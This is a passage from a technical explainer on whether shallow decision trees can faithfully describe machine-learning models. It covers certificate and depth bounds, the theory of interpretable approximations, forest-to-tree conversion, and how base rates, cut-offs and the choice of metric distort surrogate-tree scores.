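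In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves more generally that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A small tree can still match a large network exactly, because the theorem concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the network. A network with a billion parameters can compute the same function as a ten-line program.

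### Two short rules that need deep trees

Some rules that can be stated in one sentence cannot be translated into a shallow tree. One example is a lamp with 20 switches, each of which turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. Whether the lamp is on depends on the parity of the switches, that is, whether an odd or even number of them are up. If a path through the tree leaves out even one switch, the lamp is on in half of the switch settings that follow that path and off in the other half. Under uniform inputs, where every setting is equally likely, every tree of depth 19 or less is therefore right exactly 50% of the time.

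*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) gives a version of this result for tree size. A tree that predicts the parity of d switches correctly on a fraction 0.5 + γ of inputs must have a size of at least γ × 2^d. With 20 switches, 60% accuracy requires a size of at least about 105,000.

Parity is an extreme case, because changing any single fact always changes the answer. Majority vote is much more ordinary. Suppose a model says "yes" when at least 51 of 101 facts are true, and that all inputs are equally likely. Since the facts all count equally, a tree of depth 5 can do no better than to ask about any five of them and predict whichever answer is more common. How often this works depends on how the five answers split:

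| Split of the five answers | How often it happens | Chance that the leading answer also wins overall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 31.25% | 62.0% |
| 5 to 0 | 6.25% | 69.5% |

The weighted average is 57.5%. A single question gives 54.0%, so the other four add only 3.5 points. The tree needs a depth of 91 to reach 90%. By the tree measure, this model looks almost as opaque as a random function, although anyone can understand it.

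### Depth and the evidence for single decisions

One way to estimate the necessary depth is to count the features that settle each decision. A certificate for an input is a set of its features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) describes certificates as succinct explanations of why a function gives a particular output. Any 51 features with the same value are a certificate for the majority vote, while a certificate for parity must include every feature.

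Let C₁ be the number of facts that is always enough to certify a "yes", and C₀ the number that is always enough to certify a "no". The shallowest exact tree must be at least as deep as the larger of the two, because the answers along any path are themselves a certificate. A classical theorem gives a limit in the other direction:

depth ≤ C₀ × C₁.

In the refusal example, suppose two facts are always enough to show that the model will refuse, and three are always enough to show that it will answer. Then an exact tree of depth 6 exists, even if the feature vocabulary contains thousands of facts.

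The proof builds the tree in rounds. Each round takes a "yes" certificate that fits the answers so far and adds questions about all the facts in it. Every "no" certificate must conflict with this "yes" certificate on at least one fact, since otherwise a single input could satisfy both and would need both outputs. So each round checks at least one new fact from every "no" certificate that is still possible. After at most C₀ rounds, the answers have either confirmed a "no" certificate or ruled all of them out. Each round adds at most C₁ questions, so the total is at most C₀ × C₁.

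A model can need a tree that is too deep to read easily, even when each of its decisions has a short justification. Suppose a model refuses a prompt if it matches any of three patterns, each consisting of three conditions, with no condition shared between patterns. The three conditions of one matching pattern are enough to justify a refusal, and three failed conditions, one from each pattern, are enough to justify an answer. But in the worst case a tree has to check all nine conditions to determine whether the model will refuse.

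Exact certificates are often too demanding for large models. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, allow a small error rate ε, so fixing the chosen features must preserve the output with probability at least 1 − ε when the others vary at random. In some functions, one feature determines the output 99% of the time, but the only exact certificate contains every feature.

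Blanc and colleagues use a theorem by Clifford Smyth that links average certificate size to the depth of trees that are right on most inputs. They apply it to explain models whose trees are too large to write down. Their algorithm computes only the path that a single input takes through such a tree. At each step, it adds the feature that, when fixed, makes the output least likely to change as the other features vary randomly.

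For most inputs, the size of the resulting certificate depends on the model's average certificate size and the permitted error, but not on the total number of features. An earlier greedy method had no such guarantee, and Blanc and colleagues point out that it can return nearly all the features even when the average exact certificate has only two. Their guarantee assumes yes-or-no features and uniform inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to text or patient records, where features are correlated.

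### Three possible cases

Parity and majority are single examples. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, by Bressan and colleagues, asks what can happen in general. The theory has three ingredients:

- The concept c is the set of inputs to which the model answers "yes".
- The base class H is the set of questions that the tree may ask, such as "is feature 3 above 0.7?".
- The error ε is the probability that the tree and the model disagree on an input drawn from a distribution P.

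The concept c is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution P and every ε above zero, some finite tree built from H, of any depth, has an error of at most ε. The concept is *interpretable* by H if the tree's depth also stays within a limit f(ε), which depends on the error but is the same for all distributions. This limit only has to hold when ε is below some threshold, which may depend on P.

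One might expect many degrees of interpretability, with the depth growing slowly for some models and quickly for others as the permitted error shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases:

1. The concept is not approximable.
2. It is approximable, but no limit on the depth holds for all distributions.
3. A single constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error.

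This result requires H to have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit on how many inputs its questions can divide up in every possible way. Questions that compare one of a fixed set of features with a threshold meet this condition. If H doesn't meet it, the depth in the third case grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), and Bressan and colleagues leave open whether a constant depth would still be enough.

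Their main example is a model that says "yes" to points inside a ball. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and the same disc can fall into any of the three cases:

- If the tree may only ask about the horizontal coordinate, the disc is not approximable. The tree can't distinguish a point inside the disc from one directly above it and outside.
- If the tree may ask which side of any straight line a point lies on, it can approximate the disc as closely as necessary by cutting the plane into small pieces. But if the inputs crowd closer and closer to the edge of the disc, the tree needs ever more cuts, so there is no general limit on the depth.
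- If no inputs lie in a thin ring just outside the disc, a constant depth is enough. The tree only has to check whether a point is inside a polygon that contains the disc and whose corners stay within the ring.

In the last case, a regular polygon with m sides drawn around a disc of radius 1 has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/m) from the centre. If the empty ring has a width of 0.1, eight sides are enough, so the tree needs at most eight questions. A ring of width 0.01 needs 23 sides.

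### Why there are no cases in between

The proof depends on trees that are only slightly better than guessing. For a fixed small advantage γ, the question is whether there is a depth d such that, for every distribution of inputs, some tree of depth d is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

The other possibility is that for every depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth fails. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions, giving less weight to the harder ones. A tree with a small enough error on the mixture must also do well on one of the hard distributions, so it must be deep. For any proposed limit f(ε), they can choose the distributions so that the required depth exceeds it, which gives the second case.

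Now suppose there is such a depth. The argument then follows boosting, a technique for combining many weak predictors into a strong one:

1. Take a finite set of inputs. A theorem from game theory turns "for every distribution, some tree is slightly better than guessing" into "some random mixture of trees is slightly better than guessing on every single input".
2. Draw a number of trees, r, from this mixture. If r is large enough, the majority of them is right on every input in the set.
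3. Combine the trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf predicts the majority of the votes along its path. The combined tree has a depth of at most r × d.
4. Choose the finite set so that it represents the distribution P well. A tree that is right on the whole set then has an error of at most ε under P.

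The necessary r depends on γ, d and the VC dimension, but not on P or ε, so the depth is constant even though the questions in the tree may change. For example, suppose a model outputs "yes" only for the number 0, and each question in the tree tests whether a number is between 1 and n, for any choice of n. One question is always enough, but a smaller permitted error requires a larger n, so no single tree works for every permitted error.

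### What the three cases leave out

A constant depth can be large. The parity of 1,000 yes-or-no facts belongs to the third case, because a tree of depth 1,000 computes it exactly for every distribution. A model that depends on only one fact belongs to the same case, as does any function of finitely many yes-or-no facts if the tree can test each of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of two such models is easier to read.

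Bressan and colleagues also prove a limit with explicit numbers, which holds for any base class. If trees of depth d always achieve an advantage of γ, then a depth of about

(d / 2γ²) × ln(1 / 2ε)

is enough for an error of ε. Suppose trees of depth 3 are right at least 60% of the time under every distribution, so γ is 0.1. For 95% agreement, the formula gives a depth of about 345. This is only an upper limit, and a much shallower tree may exist, but it shows how far a mathematical guarantee can be from a tree that a person could follow.

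The theory also doesn't cover how much data or computing time finding the tree takes. It requires good trees for every distribution, whereas a surrogate-tree score uses only one. A model in the second case can still have a very accurate shallow tree on the inputs it receives, as a disc does when few inputs fall near its edge.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, or perceptron, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. The majority vote is a linear classifier with equal weights, so not every linear classifier can be translated into a shallow tree. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that if the features can take arbitrarily large values, then for any fixed tree size there are points in the plane that a straight line separates perfectly but that every tree of that size classifies barely better than guessing.

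It helps if the data have a margin, meaning that no input is close to the boundary between "yes" and "no". With the features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, the data have margin γ if the weighted sum is at least γ for every "yes" and at most −γ for every "no".

With a margin of γ, at least one feature must be informative by itself. The proof is simplest when every feature is −1 or 1. We can take all the weights to be positive, reversing features where necessary. On each input, the features that agree with the correct answer must then outweigh those that disagree by at least γ, so they hold at least (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight. This holds for every input, so it also holds on average, and at least one feature must therefore agree with the answer on at least (1 + γ)/2 of inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove essentially the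 same result for numerical features.

The majority vote is hard for a tree to predict when the margin γ is small. If all inputs are equally likely, many votes are as close as 51 to 50, so γ is only 1/101. Suppose instead that every vote is 80 to 21, in either direction, with the minority spread at random. Then γ is 59/101, or 0.58, and a tree with one question predicts the result 79% of the time. The score at depth 5 rises from 57.5% to 94%, even though the model is the same, because the inputs no longer include close votes.

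After a tree's first question, the inputs in each branch still have the same margin, so there is always another informative question to ask. From this, Moshkovitz and colleagues derive a limit on the trees that a CART-type algorithm grows. To reach an error of ε, the tree needs a size of at most

(1/ε)^O(1/γ²),

where O(1/γ²) means 1/γ² times some constant. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. Unlike the theory of the three cases, this result covers an algorithm that people actually use, as well as the existence of the tree.

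To see how realistic the assumption is, they measured the margins of 13 real data sets, after removing enough examples to make the rest linearly separable. They also fitted ordinary trees to the true answers, without removing any examples. Here are four of the data sets:

| Data set | Examples removed | Margin γ | 1/γ² | Questions in the fitted tree | Tree's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
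| Mushroom | 0% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 10.8 | 100% |
| Ficobin | 30% | 0.33 | about 9 | 30.6 | 71% |
| Heart | 11% | 0.0003 | about 11 million | 20.3 | 76% |
| Spambase | 6% | 0.000002 | 250 billion | 153.9 | 92% |

The margins are far too small for the formula to be useful in practice. Even for Ficobin, allowing an error of 10% gives a size limit of about a billion, assuming the unknown constant is only 1. Yet the mushroom data, with a much smaller margin, need only about 11 questions. A tree can be far smaller than the limit because a few features may carry most of the information.

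Moshkovitz and colleagues also fitted risk scores, which add up points for each condition an input meets and predict "yes" if the total is high enough. A risk score is equivalent to a tree that has the same question at every node on a level, so a score with 10 conditions could need a tree with up to 1,024 leaves. On the Adult data set, a risk score with six conditions was 81% accurate, and a tree with 414 questions was 83% accurate. A smaller tree might have done nearly as well, since the fitting procedure selected settings for accuracy alone. But the comparison shows that how complicated a task looks can depend on the form of the model.

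### Turning a forest into a single tree

A random forest already consists of trees, so it can always be translated into a single tree. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest on every input. They prove that its depth is at most the sum of the depths of the trees in the forest, because one can attach the trees to each other's leaves and count the votes, as in the boosting argument. Some specially designed forests need a tree of this full depth.

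Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Even checking that a given tree always matches the forest is NP-hard. Vidal and colleagues nevertheless found exact smallest trees for six data sets, using an algorithm that divides the space of inputs into boxes and reuses its solutions for smaller boxes. Each forest had ten trees of depth 3, so the upper limit was 30. In this table, the exact trees have the smallest possible depth:

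| Data set | Depth, exact tree | Leaves, exact tree | Depth after pruning | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| FICO | 8.6 | 71.3 | 6.5 | 15.8 |
| Diabetes | 9.6 | 460.1 | 9.4 | 79.0 |
| Breast cancer | 12.5 | 2,279.4 | 9.1 | 35.9 |
| Average of all six | 9.3 | 567.0 | 7.4 | 32.8 |

Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth gave an average of 227 leaves, but increased the average depth to 11.8.

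The pruning step removes every question that has no training examples on one side. On the breast cancer dataset, this removes over 98% of the leaves. Most of the exact tree therefore describes what the forest would do with inputs that never came up in training, some of which may be impossible. Because pruning removes only empty branches, the pruned tree still matches the forest on every training example, but it may differ on new inputs. Vidal and colleagues report that the pruned tree's average F1 against the true answers is 0.729, compared with 0.728 for the forest, but they don't report how often the two agree.

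These forests are more complicated than the individual trees in them but far simpler than the worst case. They are also very small, and the time needed to find the exact tree grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster method that still guarantees an exact match took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 6.74 seconds for the method that finds the smallest depth, but its trees were about 23% deeper. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) instead rebuilds a forest as a tree whose questions can combine several features, which changes the base class as well as the search.

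### A gap between trees and neural networks

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies how well a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can imitate a tree, which is the reverse translation. A tree with yes-or-no outputs gives 1 inside certain boxes in the input space and 0 outside them, so its output jumps at the edges. A ReLU network computes a continuous score, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope.

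Kumar measures how much weight this requires with Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight that an infinitely wide network of this kind needs to produce a given score. For a function of one feature that is flat at both ends, it is the total amount by which the slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width w has a slope that goes from 0 to 1/w and back, so its total variation is 2/w. This is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 2,000 for a width of 0.001, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a jump.

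Kumar proves that the total variation of a tree's output is infinite for any number of features. With more than one feature, replacing each yes-or-no question with a ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves it infinite. Blurring the whole function with a bell curve makes the total variation finite, but Kumar's upper limit on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

The gap disappears if only the final classification matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite total variation that is at least 1 exactly on the points inside a box, so comparing the score with 1 reproduces the tree's decisions. A network can match a tree on every label even if their scores differ considerably, so a surrogate tree may be much better at predicting a network's yes-or-no decisions than its probabilities. Kumar starts with a tree and looks for a network to match it, so the result doesn't show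 that networks can't be translated into shallow trees.

### Comparing models by how easily they answer questions

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model without translating them into trees. They treat one kind of model as more interpretable than another if a computer can answer a given question about its decisions more easily. All inputs are yes-or-no features, and the questions include:

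- **Smallest change:** how few features would have to change to reverse the decision?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest certificate for the decision?
- **Counting:** if we fix some of the features, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"?

In this table, "fast" means that computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

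| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder than NP) |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees and perceptrons are at least as easy as neural networks on every question, which agrees with common opinion, but neither of the two is always easier than the other. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision, a computer can rank the features by how much they contribute to it and take them in order until the remaining features can't reverse it. A tree has no such ranking. Its path gives a sufficient reason immediately, but a smaller one may exist, and finding the smallest is NP-complete. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easier for a tree, because a computer can add up the inputs that reach each "yes"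 leaf. For a perceptron, it has to count the combinations of weights that exceed a threshold.

The majority vote does well by this standard. All its weights are equal, and Barceló and colleagues show that counting is also fast for perceptrons when the weights are small whole numbers. A computer can therefore easily answer all three questions about some models that need a tree of depth 101.

They also show that finding the smallest change is harder for neural networks with 36 layers than for those with six, given a standard type of assumption in complexity theory and limits on the precision of the weights.

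These results concern the hardest cases for a computer, and Barceló and colleagues don't present them as the definitive account of interpretability. Most definitions of it refer to people, who may find a question difficult even when a computer can answer it instantly. For example, nobody could read a tree with a million leaves, but it counts as easy on the smallest-change question because computing time is measured relative to the size of the tree.

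### What a low score can mean

If a fitted shallow tree matches the model poorly, that doesn't prove that no good shallow tree exists, partly because finding the best tree is a hard problem. Even if no good tree of the chosen depth exists, some of the possible reasons have nothing to do with the model being hard to understand.

The model may add up many small pieces of evidence, as the majority vote does. A researcher can check for this by fitting a linear surrogate to the same labels and features. The surrogate would agree with the majority vote on every input, compared with 57.5% for the depth-5 tree. But a poor linear fit wouldn't show that the model has no simple rule. The parity of 20 facts can be stated in one sentence, yet a linear classifier agrees with it on at most 59% of inputs when inputs are uniform.

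The model may instead follow many separate short rules. The three patterns with three conditions each are a small example. A model with hundreds of patterns would need an enormous tree, even though each refusal would still have a short explanation. Looking for certificates for a sample of decisions could reveal this. If most certificates are small, people can understand individual decisions even if they can't understand the whole model at once.

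The case for calling the model opaque is stronger if the linear surrogate also fits badly and the certificates are large, but it is not conclusive, because parity fails both tests too. A low score alone supports only the claim that the researcher found no tree of that depth, using those features, that imitates the model well on those inputs.

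## How label frequency and scoring choices change the result

A tree's score also depends on how common the label is among the test inputs and how the researcher turns the tree's errors into a number. Both can change the score a lot even when the tree and the model stay the same.

### The effect of the base rate

Take a tree that asks no questions and always predicts the positive label. If the base rate is p, a share p of all inputs are true positives, a share 1 − p are false positives, and there are no false negatives. The tree's F1 is therefore

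2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p).

Marking every input as positive gives an F1 of 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. An F1 of 0.90 is therefore excellent for a rare label, but worse than marking everything as positive when the base rate is 90%. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that no other way of guessing without information has a higher expected F1. If *a* inputs are positive, the base rate is *p*, and a guesser marks *c* inputs as positive at random, the expected F1 is 2*cp* / (*a* + *c*). This rises with *c*, so the best guess is to mark every input as positive.

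For a tree that does ask questions, let r be its recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of negative inputs that it wrongly marks as positive. Then

F1 = 2rp / (p(1 + r) + f(1 − p)).

The next table applies this formula to two invented trees. Tree A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Tree B makes fewer positive predictions, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

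| Base rate | F1, always positive | F1, tree A | F1, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 inputs include 100 positives. Tree A finds 95 of them but also labels 495 negatives as positive, so 16% of its positive predictions are correct. Tree B scores higher than Tree A at this base rate but much lower at 50%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) describes the same kind of reversal between two classifiers and warns that people could pick the base rate at which their method wins.

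F1 does not reliably show which of two data sets is harder to predict, because it changes with the share of positives. In *Anomaly Detection* (2021), a hard artificial data set got a higher F1 than an easy one after the share of positives was changed. Among real data sets, kdd cup had a lower F1 than two others under one way of splitting the data into training and test sets, and a higher F1 under another, which changed the share of positives in the test sets. Ranking models by the F1 of their surrogate trees can mislead in the same way if the models show the behaviour at different rates.

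### Scores from balanced samples

In the Othello thesis, Zhang fitted trees to equal numbers of examples with each unit on and off, and the validation scores appear to come from the same balanced samples. In actual games, the units are on much less often. In layer 0 of the transcoder, 543 units are ever on, and an average of 13.6 are on at a time, so each of these units is on 2.5% of the time on average. The same calculation gives 1.3% for layer 1 and 7.2% for layer 5.

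A balanced score doesn't determine what the F1 would be at the natural base rate, because that depends on which errors the tree makes. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that, at a given base rate, all combinations of recall and false-positive rate with the same F1 lie on a straight line. Different points on that line lead to different scores when the base rate changes:

| F1 on a balanced sample | F1 at 2.5%, all errors are false positives | F1 at 2.5%, equal error rates on positives and negatives | F1 at 2.5%, all errors are false negatives |
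|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

The units that the thesis counts as scoring above 0.99 therefore have fairly good trees under any assumption. A score of 0.90 is much less informative, because a tree with that score may be nearly always wrong when it predicts that the unit is on, and the baseline on a balanced sample is 0.67.

Balancing is reasonable when fitting a tree, since a tree grown on very rare positives may never predict one. It is also reasonable for comparing units with different base rates. Without it, units in layer 5 would tend to score higher than units in layer 1 just because they are on more often. But a balanced score does not estimate how reliable a rule is during play, so a study that reports one should also give each unit's natural base rate.

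Researchers can get the same comparability without discarding data. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched sparse-autoencoder units in a language model to the topic tags of posts on the Stack Exchange forums. Some tags are far more common than others, so they converted every F1 to a fixed base rate p₀ by multiplying the false positives by

(1 − p₀)p / (p₀(1 − p)).

Setting p₀ to 50% gives the balanced score. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.1%, which penalises false positives much more heavily. At that rate, tree A would score 0.04 and tree B 0.21. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their results were particularly sensitive to p₀, so anyone who uses this correction needs to state the value.

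Some studies of language models go further than balancing and take half their test inputs from those that activate a unit most strongly. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether this makes overly broad explanations harder to detect. They took the correct set of inputs for each unit and added about as many random wrong ones. The correlation between explanation and activation fell noticeably for 99.9% of units with ordinary random sampling, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations.

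### One set of errors, nine scores

The next table gives tree A's scores on nine measures. At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 inputs give 95 true positives, 495 false positives, 5 false negatives and 9,405 true negatives (TN). The last column gives the best score that a tree with no splits can get on the same inputs by always predicting "on" or always predicting "off".

| Measure | Tree A, base rate 1% | Tree A, base rate 50% | No questions, base rate 1% |
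|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| F1, "on" as positive | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| F1, "off" as positive | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Macro F1, mean of the two F1 scores | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1, from average precision and recall | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0 |

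Swapping the positive and negative labels raises F1 from 0.28 to 0.97, because F1 ignores true negatives and the swap turns 9,405 of them into true positives. A study of refusals could therefore report a much higher score by treating "answers" as the positive label. The usual convention is to treat the rarer behaviour as positive. A tree without questions scores higher than tree A on fidelity, weighted F1 and the F1 for "off".

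The last three measures treat the two labels alike:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on positives and the recall on negatives.
- Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the tree's predictions and the model's behaviour, with both coded as 0 or 1. It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). For a tree that always gives the same answer the formula is 0/0, and the usual convention is to count this as 0.
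- Cohen's kappa is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is the agreement expected if the tree made the same number of positive predictions at random. Here chance agreement is already 93.2%, so the tree's 95% earns little credit.

Researchers disagree about which of these scores is best, partly because they use them for different purposes. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing automated judges that estimate how often language models misbehave. If two models' rates of misbehaviour differ by Δ, a judge with true positive rate r and false positive rate f will on average measure a difference of (r − f)Δ, and r − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. In 100,000 simulated cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the judge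 with the highest F1.

Balanced accuracy is too lenient on descriptions of rare behaviour. Suppose a unit is on 1% of the time and a tree predicts this perfectly. If we then add one false positive for every true positive, F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, while balanced accuracy only falls to 0.995. When Oikarinen and colleagues made this kind of change for real units, F1 fell noticeably for 99.8% of them, and balanced accuracy for only 54%.

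Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer Matthews correlation to F1 because it is high only if a classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer it to balanced accuracy. However, Matthews correlation depends on the base rate, as the fall from 0.90 to 0.38 shows. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that Matthews correlation and kappa can sometimes rise when a classifier makes an additional error.

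If the tree is meant to describe when a rare behaviour occurs, F1 or Matthews correlation at the natural base rate is the better choice, because false positives make the description wrong. Balanced accuracy is more useful for comparing results across base rates. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a paper reports the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

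### Deciding what counts as "on"

The researcher has to convert a unit's activation to "on" or "off" before computing any of these scores. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the 2% of inputs that fit a simple rule, and of 0.5 on another 18% that follow no pattern. If any activation above zero counts as "on", the base rate is 20%, and a tree that has learned the rule has a recall of 10% and an F1 of 0.18, which is below the baseline of 0.33. If the cut-off is a tenth of the maximum, as in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the base rate is 2% and the same tree has an F1 of 1.

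The higher cut-off is justified only if the weak activations have little effect on the network, which a researcher can test by setting them to zero. A cut-off based on the maximum activation also depends on a single observation, so one unusually strong activation can change many examples from "on" to "off". Zhang's sparse units avoid the problem because each learns its own threshold in training and outputs exactly zero below it.

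Another solution is to score the activation itself. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different measures matched units to the concepts those units were known to represent, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation with the raw activations scored 0.88, and F1 scored 0.81. They suggest that on-off labels lose information and that no single cut-off works well for every unit.

Each leaf of the tree also has a cut-off. It predicts the most common label, so the cut-off is 50%, which usually isn't the best one for F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the predicted probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 that any cut-off can achieve. In the refusal example, if the model had answered 19 more of the prompts that mention a weapon or a drug, it would have refused only 49.9% of them. The leaf for those prompts would then stop predicting "refusal", and the depth-1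 tree's F1 would be 0. If the leaf predicted "refusal" anyway, F1 on the training data would be 0.61, so the best cut-off is about 30%, well below 49.9%.

Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the highest F1 can select a cut-off that did well by chance, especially for rare labels. Lipton and colleagues simulated a model whose scores were unrelated to the true labels. Marking every input as positive gives the highest expected F1 for such a model, but when positives were rare, the cut-off with the highest F1 on the data often marked only a few inputs as positive. Its F1 would usually be lower on new data.

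### Easy labels, hard labels and averages

The same model can look simple or complicated depending on which part of its behaviour the tree has to predict. OthelloGPT's top prediction is a legal move 99.99% of the time, so a tree with no questions that always predicts "legal" has an F1 above 0.9999 when the label is "the top prediction is legal". The same tree has an F1 of 0 when the label is "the top prediction is illegal", and finding those rare failures may be very difficult. Predicting whether the network favours a particular square is another task. To avoid picking a flattering label, a researcher can choose the label before seeing any scores, or report scores for every label of the same kind, such as all 60 playable squares.

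Reporting results for many labels requires some way of averaging their scores, and the choice of average can hide differences between labels. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels with base rates of 50% and 10%. Trees that always predict "positive" score 0.67 and 0.18, for a plain average of 0.42. Predicting the rare label perfectly would raise the average to 0.84, while predicting the common one perfectly would raise it only to 0.59. The rare label has more influence on the plain average because its score has more room to improve, even though this average is often said to treat all labels equally.

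An average can also hide labels the classifier has learned nothing about. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier to assign 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and set its cut-offs to maximise the plain average of F1. The classifier assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

Zhang also calculates an average F1 that weights each unit by how often it is on. One autoencoder unit in layer 1, which tracks whether squares 16 and 17 are both still unplayed, stayed on for 27 moves in a row. Its two-question rule has an F1 of 0.994. Units like this would dominate the weighted average, even if most units in the layer had no good tree.

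The name "macro F1" is used for two different measures. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, while others average precision and recall across the classes and then compute F1 from those averages. For tree A, the two versions give 0.62 and 0.72, and Opitz reports that they can differ by as much as 0.5. In a sample of 42 papers describing classification competitions, Opitz found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. One competing team had trained its system with the wrong version of macro F1.

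### Few positives and reused validation data

Zhang's thesis scores units with as few as three "on" examples. With 49 or fewer positives, a single false positive or false negative pushes F1 below 0.99, so these units pass the threshold only if the tree makes no errors. Passing is weak evidence when there are so few positives to test. If a tree catches all 30 positives in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If it catches all three of three, the rate could be as high as 63%. One of the layer 4 units that Zhang inspected by hand had 30 positive examples in total and a tree with an F1 of 1.000. Jørgensen and Hansen left out every tag with fewer than 50 positives.

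An approximate confidence interval for F1 is simple to calculate for larger samples. Let J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of cases marked positive by either the tree or the model that are marked positive by both. Then F1 = 2J / (1 + J), and J is an ordinary proportion. The depth-2 refusal tree has a J of 160/230, or 0.696, with a standard error of √(0.696 × 0.304 / 230) = 0.030. The 95% interval for J is 0.636 to 0.755, which corresponds to an F1 between 0.78 and 0.86.

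At depth 3, the first refusal model's F1 of 0.88 has an interval of about 0.85 to 0.91, and the second model's F1 of 0.91 has an interval of about 0.88 to 0.94. A test set with 200 refusals is therefore too small to show which model is simpler at that depth. These intervals assume that the inputs are independent. Because positions from the same board game are not independent, a researcher testing a board-game model should instead repeatedly resample whole games with replacement and measure how much F1 varies between samples.

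Choosing a tree on the same data used to score it tends to inflate the score, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for this. Zhang used validation F1 to choose the depth of each unit's tree, then reported the same F1. Suppose ten trees are equally good and chance moves each score by about 0.02. If these chance effects were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by 0.03 on average. Trees of neighbouring depths make many of the same errors, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it grows when there are few positives. With only one positive and one negative validation example, a tree that guesses at random gets an F1 of 1 a quarter of the time, and trying more depths gives more chances of a perfect score.

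A separate test set removes this bias. *Interpreting Random Forests* scores its surrogates on independent test data and repeats each simulation 100 times with new data, which also shows how much the scores vary. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer of the language model and seven forums, then added a second layer and four more forums that they had not used for tuning.

### What to report with a score

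For the depth-2 refusal tree, a report that others could compare with their own results would contain the following:

- **Label and base rate:** refusal, 200 of 1,000 test prompts (20%), with no balancing.
- **Counts:** 160 true positives, 30 false positives, 40 false negatives and 770 true negatives.
- **F1 for refusals:** 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.86. Always predicting "refusal" scores 0.33.
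- **Fidelity:** 93%. Always predicting "answer" scores 80%.
- **Data:** the researcher chose the depth and all cut-offs on separate validation prompts and used the test prompts only once.

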